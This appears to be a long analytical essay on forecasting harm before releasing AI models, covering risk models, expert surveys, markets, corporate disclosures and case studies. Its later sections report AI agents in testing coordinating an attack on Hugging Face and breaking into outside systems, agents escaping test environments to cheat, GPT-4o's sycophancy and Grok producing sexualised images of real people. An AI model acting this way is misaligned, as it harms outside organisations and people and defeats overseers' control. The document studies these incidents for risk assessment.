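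The harm would be about $1.7 million a year if every quantity except the success rate were at the bottom of its range, and $2.4 billion if they were all at the top. Both extremes are unlikely because all the errors would have to be in the same direction. As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated that ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year if other criminals earned as much per person as these gangs. That is reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024.

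The estimates are much weaker when they have to account for AI. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then gave final ones. The study used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). The experts disagreed far more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about chances of success. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

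Because experts' time is scarce, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the other eight scenarios. They could compare its estimates with those of human experts only on the ransomware scenario. Its estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates for some other quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times larger than Claude's. In two scenarios, late-2025 AI appeared to reduce harm, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which pulled down the average.

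Murray and colleagues rightly say that their results should not be treated as forecasts. They assume that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of, without safeguards, and that defenders don't adapt. A developer choosing between full and restricted release needs to know how much the restrictions would reduce the harm, but the model leaves this out. The quantities in the model also affect one another. In the ransomware scenario, a gang takes in about $210,000 per member in a year, before costs. If AI doubled the success rate, this income would double, and more people would presumably take up ransomware. The experts estimated the number of gangs separately and may not have allowed for this.

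Still, a model like this shows where people disagree. If one expert expects 12 gangs and another 60, they can argue about that number instead of about whether the risk is "significant". Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest that developers could build such models, independent experts could audit them, and regulators could compare the results with a limit set in advance. They also found that the five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, always combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for large AI models.

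### From cyberattacks to biology

Ransomware is a favourable case for forecasting, because criminals attack companies every day and insurers, police and security firms keep records. Even so, data on cybercrime are too incomplete to show directly how much AI adds to the damage, according to *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*. Anterola and colleagues adopt a baseline of $500 billion a year. If AI raised that by a tenth, the extra $50 billion would fall within the uncertainty around the estimate, so even a correct forecast that a new model would add that much might never be confirmed.

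Forecasters have hardly any record of biological attacks to start from. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The estimated increase in expected deaths is 12,000 a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, all with high uncertainty.

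These numbers are hard to test against history. By the 3/n rule, even 50 years without such an epidemic would show only that the yearly probability was below about 6%, which is 40 times the estimate without AI. The reviewers' agreement is also weak evidence, because they had read the same report and lacked the same data.

### What an expert's 10% is worth

A quicker approach is to ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025, in which participants answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answered again. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities.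 With practical safeguards in place, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 were above 5%.

These numbers are alarming, but they depend heavily on the definition of a catastrophe, which includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 4% increase sustained for five years would add $100 billion in losses. An expert who counted losses that way could assign a high probability to a catastrophe from AI-enabled attacks without expecting anyone to die.

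The figures are also averages, so a few extreme answers can move them a long way. If nine experts say 2% and the tenth says 82%, the average is 10%. The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how precisely the study measured the average opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth.

The 24 probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent either, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone design a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen risks of 10% each, if treated as independent, would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

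Saeri and colleagues say that the numbers summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The study can reasonably help a government decide which risks to look at first, but it can't supply a number for a release gate. If the threshold were 1% over the same five years, all 24 risks would exceed it and every release would stop. The probabilities also concern AI as a whole, so they don't show how much any one model adds to the risk.

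### Forecasts with and without safeguards

Conditional forecasts are closer to what a developer needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions about AI.

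| Assumption | Median expert's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove about nine tenths of the increase, lowering the figure from 1.25% to 0.4%. A release gate requires this kind of comparison, but a single developer could implement only the part of the package that protects its own models against jailbreaks. The package also includes a legal duty for DNA companies to screen their customers and orders, which a developer can't impose.

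The experts gave a higher risk if AI passed a test about laboratory problems than if it enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. This is a reason to be cautious about their forecasts, because making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic. The gap is small and may be noise, but if it is, a developer shouldn't rely on differences of this size.

The forecasts of timing did badly. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the survey answers are taken literally, this should have raised the median expert's forecast for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. But when the institute later asked a different group of 77 people a similar question, the median was still 0.3%. Because the groups differed, this doesn't mean anyone contradicted themselves. People answering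 the first survey may also have imagined a world in which AI was much more dangerous in general, and passing the test may have looked less frightening once it had happened. In that case, the rise to 1.5% was never a good estimate of the risk that the ability itself would add.

### A trial that surprised the forecasters

Answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping a beginner do it. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested whether AI models help beginners in a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. For eight weeks, 153 novices with minimal instructions attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces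 of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected forecasts from 77 people before they had been told the results. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast of the success rate | Internet only | Internet and AI |
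|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five successful novices without AI and four with it, so the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. But chance probably doesn't explain why the forecasts were too high. With four successes among about 77 people, the 95% interval is roughly 2% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' forecast of 16%.

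The superforecasters did best overall, and the virologists, who know the most about this kind of work, did worst. Perhaps experts forget how hard the tasks are for a beginner. The ranking is less clear for the effect of AI. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third, which was closer to the actual result.

Forecasters had therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass the virology test, and then overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) sharpens the contrast by reporting that people with limited training who used AI performed at or above expert level on biology tasks done at a computer. A developer can't correct these errors by raising or lowering every forecast, because the forecasts were too low at one step of the path to harm and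 too high at another.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without, so the forecasters treated laboratory skill as relevant.

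The forecasters expected less dramatic results, with median forecasts for the AI group of 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts look low given the virology test. The models in the trial are well over a year old, so its result is poor evidence about a model released in December 2026.

### Why a market price can be wrong for years

Markets are an attractive way to forecast harm because traders lose money when they are wrong. But traders may not find it worthwhile to correct a wrong price on an unlikely event that is some years away.

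Prediction markets can overstate small, long-term risks because traders earn too little by correcting the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI-assisted attack kills 100,000 people within two years, and it trades at 5 cents. A trader who is certain that no such attack will happen can buy the opposite contract for 95 cents and collect $1 at the end, a gain of about 5% over two years. A savings account paying 4% a year would earn more than 8%, so the trader has little reason to buy. The market price can then imply a 5% risk even if nobody believes the risk is that high.

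With these interest rates, any price up to about 7.5 cents could persist in the same way. The biorisk study's whole range, from 0.3% to 1.5%, falls below that level, so prices in such a market could not distinguish between the values in it. Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on traders' money, but fees and small profits would still discourage people from researching the question. Prices are likely to be much more informative about fairly common events whose markets settle within months, such as a company reporting a security breach this quarter.

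### AI forecasters and growth that stops

AI systems, which Abaluck would use as evaluators, will answer a rare question without any prospect of profit. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models make worse long-range forecasts when a quantity's growth has been accelerating and may suddenly break. This is an important exception to the improvement one might expect from better models.

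Researchers first saw more capable models forecast worse at long horizons in a strategy game in which simulated civilisations expand, fight and collapse. The models forecast quantities such as a civilisation's territory or treasury, giving a range of possible values. At the shortest horizon, more capable models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between general ability and accuracy. At the longest horizon, the correlation was −0.42.

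To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until public health measures caused a sudden drop. The correlation was −0.62, but it was +0.61 when they replaced the exponential growth with steady growth and kept the drop. The problem therefore comes from accelerating growth followed by a sudden drop. More capable models detect the growth better and extrapolate it further, so the top of their forecast range is far too high.

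The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices before the 2008 crash, and hyperinflation. The best evidence comes from measles in the United States between 1928 and 1962, because the researchers used every season with adequate data instead of choosing cases they knew had ended in a reversal. The correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks. Warning the models that the trend might not continue helped little on most of the data. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation, but still followed the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

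The usual way of scoring AI forecasters misses this failure. Suppose a country has 1,000 cases of a disease, and two models each give an 80% chance that there will be more next month. The first model's range goes up to 3,000 cases and the second's goes up to 3 million. If the number is 1,500, both get the same Brier score on the yes-or-no question. A score that covered the whole range would be much worse for the second model. In the strategy game, more capable models scored better on yes-or-no questions but gave worse ranges. Merrill and colleagues point out that existing forecasting benchmarks for AI use only yes-or-no or threshold scores.

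The finding matters for incident forecasts because recorded AI incidents have been growing at an accelerating rate, and new safeguards or laws could break that trend. A capable model asked to forecast incidents in 2030 might well assume, as the hackathon team did, that the trend will continue. However, the correlations are moderate, and the interval for the strategy game's correlation of −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02. Most of the tests also used unlabelled numbers and restricted the models' reasoning, though in the strategy game the effect was stronger among models that reasoned normally.

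The study also mainly covers false alarms, in which the models predicted growth that then stopped. A catastrophe from a new AI model would more likely follow the opposite pattern, with few incidents for years and then a very large one. It is still unknown whether more capable models are better or worse at predicting that pattern.

### Practice on ordinary questions

Catastrophes are too rare for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. Each year without an epidemic favours the first expert very slightly. The evidence would favour 0.3% by 20 to 1 only after nearly 250 such years, and only if the underlying risk stayed the same throughout.

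Abaluck's remedy is to trust forecasters who have done well on more ordinary questions, and Parry and colleagues' survey allows a rough test of it. The 15 people who had forecast the laboratory trial most accurately put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. But the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. A developer who consulted only these 15 could still find one who considered the risk negligible and another who thought it high enough to hold back a model.

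## How did earlier predictions made before release turn out?

Companies and their critics have often correctly predicted the broad kind of harm, especially when something similar had already happened, but they have rarely said how much of it to expect. In two of the best-documented failures, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and Grok's sexualised images, somebody had raised a concern before the launch and the company went ahead anyway.

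### What companies told their investors

The largest comparison of warnings with incidents uses documents written for investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues checked whether companies had described the right AI risks before incidents happened:

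1. They collected 9,001 incidents dated from 2016 to September 2026 from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and merged duplicates.
2. They identified the companies that had provided or deployed each system and gathered 18,229 filings from the 328 that report to the SEC.
3. Two Claude models sorted the incidents, and every passage about AI in the filings' risk sections, into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities.
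4. For each incident, they checked whether the company's filings named that type of risk before the incident, and whether the next filing did.

For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed both before and after.

| When the filings named the risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

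Companies had named the risk type in a filing before the incident in 44.8% of cases. They had done so for 62% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable behaviour and security holes, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power. Including filings made after the incident raises these figures to 67% and 2%.

The sorting seems sound. A human coder's labels largely matched the main Claude model's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. Two models then rechecked 94 incidents that had counted as named both before and after, and each classified the earlier filing as describing the harm in 89 of them. The result depends on how finely the risks are divided. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of incidents that the filings never covered falls from 50% to 42%. It falls to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts.

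A company can do well on this measure just by listing many risks. To test for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. The overall share stayed at 45%, as it was almost guaranteed to, because shuffling changes neither the filings nor the company's mix of incidents. For system failures, the actual share was 62%, compared with 54% expected by chance. For harms to society, it was 1%, compared with 29%. So the filings did slightly better than chance on system failures, but left out harms to society far more consistently than chance would explain.

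### Why naming a risk is not forecasting it

A filing that names a type of risk gives no rate and usually no date or model, so almost nothing could prove it wrong. Microsoft's January 2023 filing included the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed", which counts as a warning about Bing Chat inventing facts in long conversations, but would count equally well for almost any other error by any Microsoft product. Tesla was more specific in its February 2021 annual report, which said that it expected further accidents causing death or injury. A Model X on Autopilot later hit five police officers, but Tesla gave no number, so its statement would have been correct whether there was one further accident or a thousand.

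In the sample of 94 incidents, about half of the matching passages described the harm for the same kind of system, and the rest were general remarks about the company's AI. More than half of the specific passages came from Tesla. If the sample is typical, fewer than one in four of the 1,901 incidents had a specific warning.

The study also doesn't count false alarms, so a company that listed all 24 types every year would score 100% even if it knew nothing about its products. Companies have been moving toward listing more types. The share of incidents of a type that companies named neither before nor after fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases of a company beginning to disclose a type of risk. Of these, 27% fell in the first three months of 2024, the first season of annual reports after ChatGPT had been out for a full year, and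 only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Companies seem to have learned more from the general discussion of AI, or from one another's disclosures, than from their own incidents.

An omission does not prove poor foresight either. A company may expect its products to spread disinformation and still leave this out of its filings because the harm will fall on other people. The 2% figure for harms to society therefore probably reflects what securities law requires companies to disclose more than what they can predict.

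The study also does not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most to release decisions, because they do not file with the SEC. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any SEC filer except Alphabet. Misuse is mostly missing too. It accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, partly because the records of many deepfakes and scams name no AI company.

### What developers wrote on model cards

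Model cards are closer to a prediction made at release, because a developer writes one to describe a particular model. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and compared the risks on the cards with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

Most developers had made no prediction. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, usually because the developer hadn't filled in the template. The other 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had some real information about risk.

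| Type of risk or harm | Share of developers' warnings | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures of capability or safety | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers wrote mostly about errors the model might make and hardly mentioned how people might misuse it, though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Academic researchers did better on malicious use, which made up 17% of the risks in a large collection of their work, but misinformation made up only 6%.

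These figures compare emphasis, so they can't show whether the risks described in any card matched what its own model later did. Many of the incidents are unrelated to the models on Hugging Face, including one in which a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray. The developers' column also counts copies, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others, so a few texts may account for a large part of the 44%. Still, the gap on malicious use is probably too wide to be explained by the counting method alone. Predicting misuse requires predicting what users will do, and someone who uploads a face generator has little information about who will download it.

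### Four ways to go wrong

Saying that a prediction "failed" can mean several things, and each calls for a different remedy:

- False alarm: someone predicts harm from a release, the release goes ahead, and the harm doesn't follow.
- Missed type: a kind of harm occurs that nobody had predicted.
- Wrong rate: the forecaster names the right kind of harm but is far off on how common it will be. OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 was an error of this kind, as were the forecasts that AI would help many more beginners through a laboratory trial.
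- Ignored forecast: the forecaster was right, but the person making the decision went ahead anyway. The GPT-4 forecasters' advice to wait might belong here, except that nobody can tell whether they were right.

More realistic tests can correct a wrong estimate of how often a type of incident will occur. They are much less help with types that the forecast missed, which someone has to find by looking for problems the forecast didn't include. More accurate forecasts also won't help if the company ignores them.

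### GPT-2: a harm that didn't show up

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions. It held back the larger ones because it feared that people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

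OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people there had discussed misusing GPT-2, but that OpenAI found only a few explicit plans and no direct misuse. The people discussing it didn't seem to understand the technology well, and OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of its own announcement. It concluded that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than it had thought.

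This looks like a false alarm, but the case can't establish that. OpenAI feared what would happen if it released the full model in February, and it didn't release it then. By the time it did, students had built similar models and researchers had spent months working on ways to detect machine-written text. The report on misuse came out with the full model, so it contains no evidence about how people used that version. Forums are also poor evidence about the groups that worried OpenAI most. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals, who are hard to monitor, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

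OpenAI also gave no date or probability for its prediction that people would use language models for disinformation. The prediction was probably too pessimistic for 2019 but correct for the following five years, since OpenAI later reported influence operations that used ChatGPT. A forecast without a date is little help in deciding whether to release a model this month.

### GPT-3: watching for the wrong misuse

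Solaiman and colleagues had also warned that an easy-to-use service for producing text in bulk would be a substantial threat, though they couldn't say when one would appear. OpenAI itself launched such a service in June 2020, offering access to its next model, GPT-3. Because the text passed through OpenAI's servers, the company could see much more of how people used the model.

Before launch, OpenAI expected mainly political disinformation from GPT-3 and, later, malware from Codex, its model for writing code. It designed its rules and monitoring around these risks. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than it had planned for, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of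 these uses, and there were others that it had anticipated but "didn't expect to be so prevalent".

The mistake also affected the safeguards. OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it later let a few customers generate longer texts, it found that the limits made little difference to how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger. A wrong forecast can do harm even when it doesn't affect the release decision, because it also determines what the company guards against.

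OpenAI didn't publish how many cases of each kind it had found, so outsiders can't tell how far off the original expectations were. The comparison is probably also unfair to the prediction about influence operations, because a competent propaganda team tries to look like an ordinary customer and is harder to spot than someone mass-producing ads for miracle cures. The case shows fairly convincingly that a company can study misuse for years, as OpenAI had, and still be surprised by what its customers do. OpenAI had an interest in looking prescient, so its admission that it was surprised is more believable.

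### GPT-4o: the testers' unease

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

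Two years earlier, OpenAI had noted in a footnote to its GPT-4 system card that sycophancy can get worse as models grow. Its staff had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's pre-launch checks did not include a test for it.

Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small number of users had liked the new version in a trial. But some of the experts who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to trust the users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

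The users' approval was misleading evidence because people tend to like being agreed with, so sycophancy can itself earn a model more thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI had also added this kind of rating to the update's training, so the trial partly measured how well the model had learned to please users. The trial measured satisfaction, but a trial with a random group of users is a good substitute for a forecast only if it measures the harm.

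The testers who objected were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Nobody predicted that the model would encourage impulsive decisions, or how often it would. Saying that OpenAI ignored experts therefore goes a bit too far. It is closer to the truth that the testers gave a vague warning but missed the type of incident. OpenAI's account is also written in hindsight. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and it doesn't say whether testers had felt uneasy about the ones that caused no trouble.

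OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when it can't measure them well and the user trials look good. This gives testers' judgement more weight in launch decisions. With very little effort, a developer could go further by asking each tester for the probability that the company will have to withdraw the update within two weeks. After twenty or thirty updates, it would know which testers' concerns to take seriously.

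### Grok: a warning with a condition

The clearest case of a correct forecast that a company didn't act on came from outside the company. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting that could produce nudity. On August 14, fifteen organisations asked US law enforcement agencies to investigate. At that point, users could not apply the setting to uploaded photos of real people. Their letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), warned that the company could remove this restriction at any moment and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

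This forecast was conditional, and its condition more or less came true. In December 2025 xAI built its image editing tools into X, Musk's social network, so that anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a picture. Users began asking it to undress people in photos that others had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the eleven days from December 29. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to about three million of the full set.

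Other counts differ mainly because they measure different things. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. The nonprofit's estimate that 23,000 images seemed to show children is less certain because it is based on about 100 images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty.

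Even if someone had turned the August warning into a precise forecasting question, people would still have disagreed about whether it came true. The letter was about the video setting, but what spread was edited images. The letter also didn't say how many images would count as a "torrent", though most people would accept three million in eleven days. It is harder to establish that the images were "nonconsensual". Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the nonprofit did not look at the original photos or the requests and did not determine who had consented. Some of the pictures may show models, imaginary people or the users themselves. Even so, it is hard to conclude from the evidence that the warning was wrong.

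Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that safety staff at X had raised the same concern, repeatedly warning managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The staff found it hard to work out which team at xAI to talk to. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team had two or three people. The reporters rely on anonymous former employees, and neither company answered their detailed questions.

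The forecast didn't require unusual skill. One person who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress people had been common since the spring of 2025 and that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a complaint about this on X got more than 27 million views. The misbehaviour rate was already high, and giving the tool to every X user would clearly multiply its use. The Consumer Federation of America called the outcome foreseeable in its second letter, *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs*, sent as the images spread, and that seems right.

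The case suggests that outsiders can forecast harm well when a company is about to give many more people access to a tool that already produces harmful output, but it doesn't show that they could do the same for a new capability. It also shows that a correct warning can achieve little when no rule requires anyone to respond. X restricted the feature to paying users on January 8 and 9, after the images had spread.

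### Models that broke out during tests

In all these cases, people encountered the model because the company had released it. But in July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while trying to do well on a test, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

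Anthropic then searched its records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. On July 30 it reported that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model that Anthropic never meant to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic later explained that a misconfiguration had left the test environment online. In the UK AI Security Institute's separate incident with Mythos 5, testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

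The general type of incident was already known. About a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, the evaluator METR noted that Anthropic had reported similar cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR's own *Frontier Risk Report* described dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's July forecast of more misaligned actions by GPT-5.6 concerned agents doing ordinary programming and included no probability that a large group of agents in a hacking test would organise an attack on another company.

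Even people who study such behaviour professionally did not expect an incident on this scale. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident". Such surprise suggests that an expert would have given the event a low probability, but it is weaker evidence than a probability written down in June. The available evidence suggests that people had identified this type of incident but badly underestimated how far it could go.

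### A gate that comes too late

A check at public release could not have prevented any of these break-ins, because the damage happened while the companies were still gathering evidence for their release decisions. Anthropic would never have made a release decision about its research model. Abaluck's proposal has a similar gap, because it would not cover tests unless the law counted them as training runs or deployments.

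A forecast about the released product would also have described the wrong system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company runs these tests without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its public models, because they aim to find out what the model can do. The laboratory version can therefore be more dangerous per use than the public one, although far fewer people use it.

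A developer could add an earlier checkpoint before the tests and ask, "If we run 10,000 hacking exercises with this model in this environment, will it gain access to any computer outside the exercise?" This is a much better forecasting question than most of those about harm, because the developer can check the answer in network logs within days. Three incidents in 141,000 runs also give a crude base rate of about one in 47,000.

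That base rate needs care, since it averages over environments that were safely sealed and a few that weren't. Suppose, with invented figures, that one run in 1,000 takes place in an environment that somebody has accidentally left online, and that the model breaks into something in one of every 50 such runs. The expected number of incidents in 141,000 runs is then

141,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 ≈ 2.8

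Tests of the model can inform only the one-in-50 figure, which is how often the model breaks in when it has the chance. The one-in-1,000 figure is a forecast of how often engineers and contractors make mistakes that give it that chance. These mistakes come in clusters, because one wrong setting affects every run in that environment. If a new model broke in every time it had the chance, the same mistakes would produce about 141 incidents.

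Checking whether an environment is online is usually easier than forecasting whether it might be, so the obvious first step is to check before every test. This would not have helped in the UK institute's case, because the model was supposed to have access. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. For tests that need a live connection, a developer still has to estimate what the model will do with it and decide whether the information from the test is worth the risk to other people's computers.

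### The warnings nobody remembers

These cases are a biased sample. People remember GPT-4o, Grok and the attack on Hugging Face because something went wrong, and journalists and investigators then looked for earlier warnings. They rarely look for warnings that came before an uneventful launch.

This can be misleading. Suppose a company makes 200 launches and at least one tester objects to half of them. Three of the 100 launches with an objection go badly, and so does one of the 100 without.

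| | Went badly | Went fine |
|---|---|---|
| A tester objected | 3 | 97 |
| Nobody objected | 1 | 99 |

Testers had warned about three of the four failures, but they had also objected to 97 launches that turned out to be harmless. Studying only the failures would therefore make it seem that the company should have acted on every objection, when doing so would have stopped all 97 harmless launches to prevent three bad ones. An objection still raised the estimated risk of failure from 1% to 3%. Whether that justifies stopping a launch depends on how bad the failure would be, so the answer is different for a flattering chatbot and a weapons risk.

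Filling in such a table for real launches would require a list of all the predictions people made beforehand, including those that did not come true. Neither of the large studies provides this. Rao and colleagues compare overall shares. Allmendinger and colleagues, who say that no earlier work had checked whether companies disclosed each incident's risk type in advance, start from incidents and work backwards. To find the false alarms, a study would have to collect the warnings first and then check what happened after release. Companies could make such a study possible by keeping dated records of objections to every launch and letting an outside auditor read them.

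OpenAI published both its successful and unsuccessful forecasts for GPT-5.4, but none of them was about harm.

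## What happens when developers forecast harm from their own products?

Nobody has scored enough of developers' harm forecasts to show whether they are biased towards releasing the model. The closest large study comes from medicine, where researchers forecasting the results of their own clinical trials were far too optimistic, although most of the trials had no commercial sponsor. Rewarding accurate forecasts would not be enough to keep a developer honest, because releasing a model can be worth far more than the reward. Outsiders could check the forecasts, but the first US state law to require outside audits only requires auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety rules.

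### Researchers judging their own trials

*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports a survey emailed to the people in charge of 4,443 newly registered trials. The survey asked for the probabilities that their trial would succeed on its main outcome, recruit as many patients as planned, and finish on time. The 740 who replied were too optimistic about all three.

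| Event | Trials with a known result | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Score for always giving the past rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the main outcome | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Finishing on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

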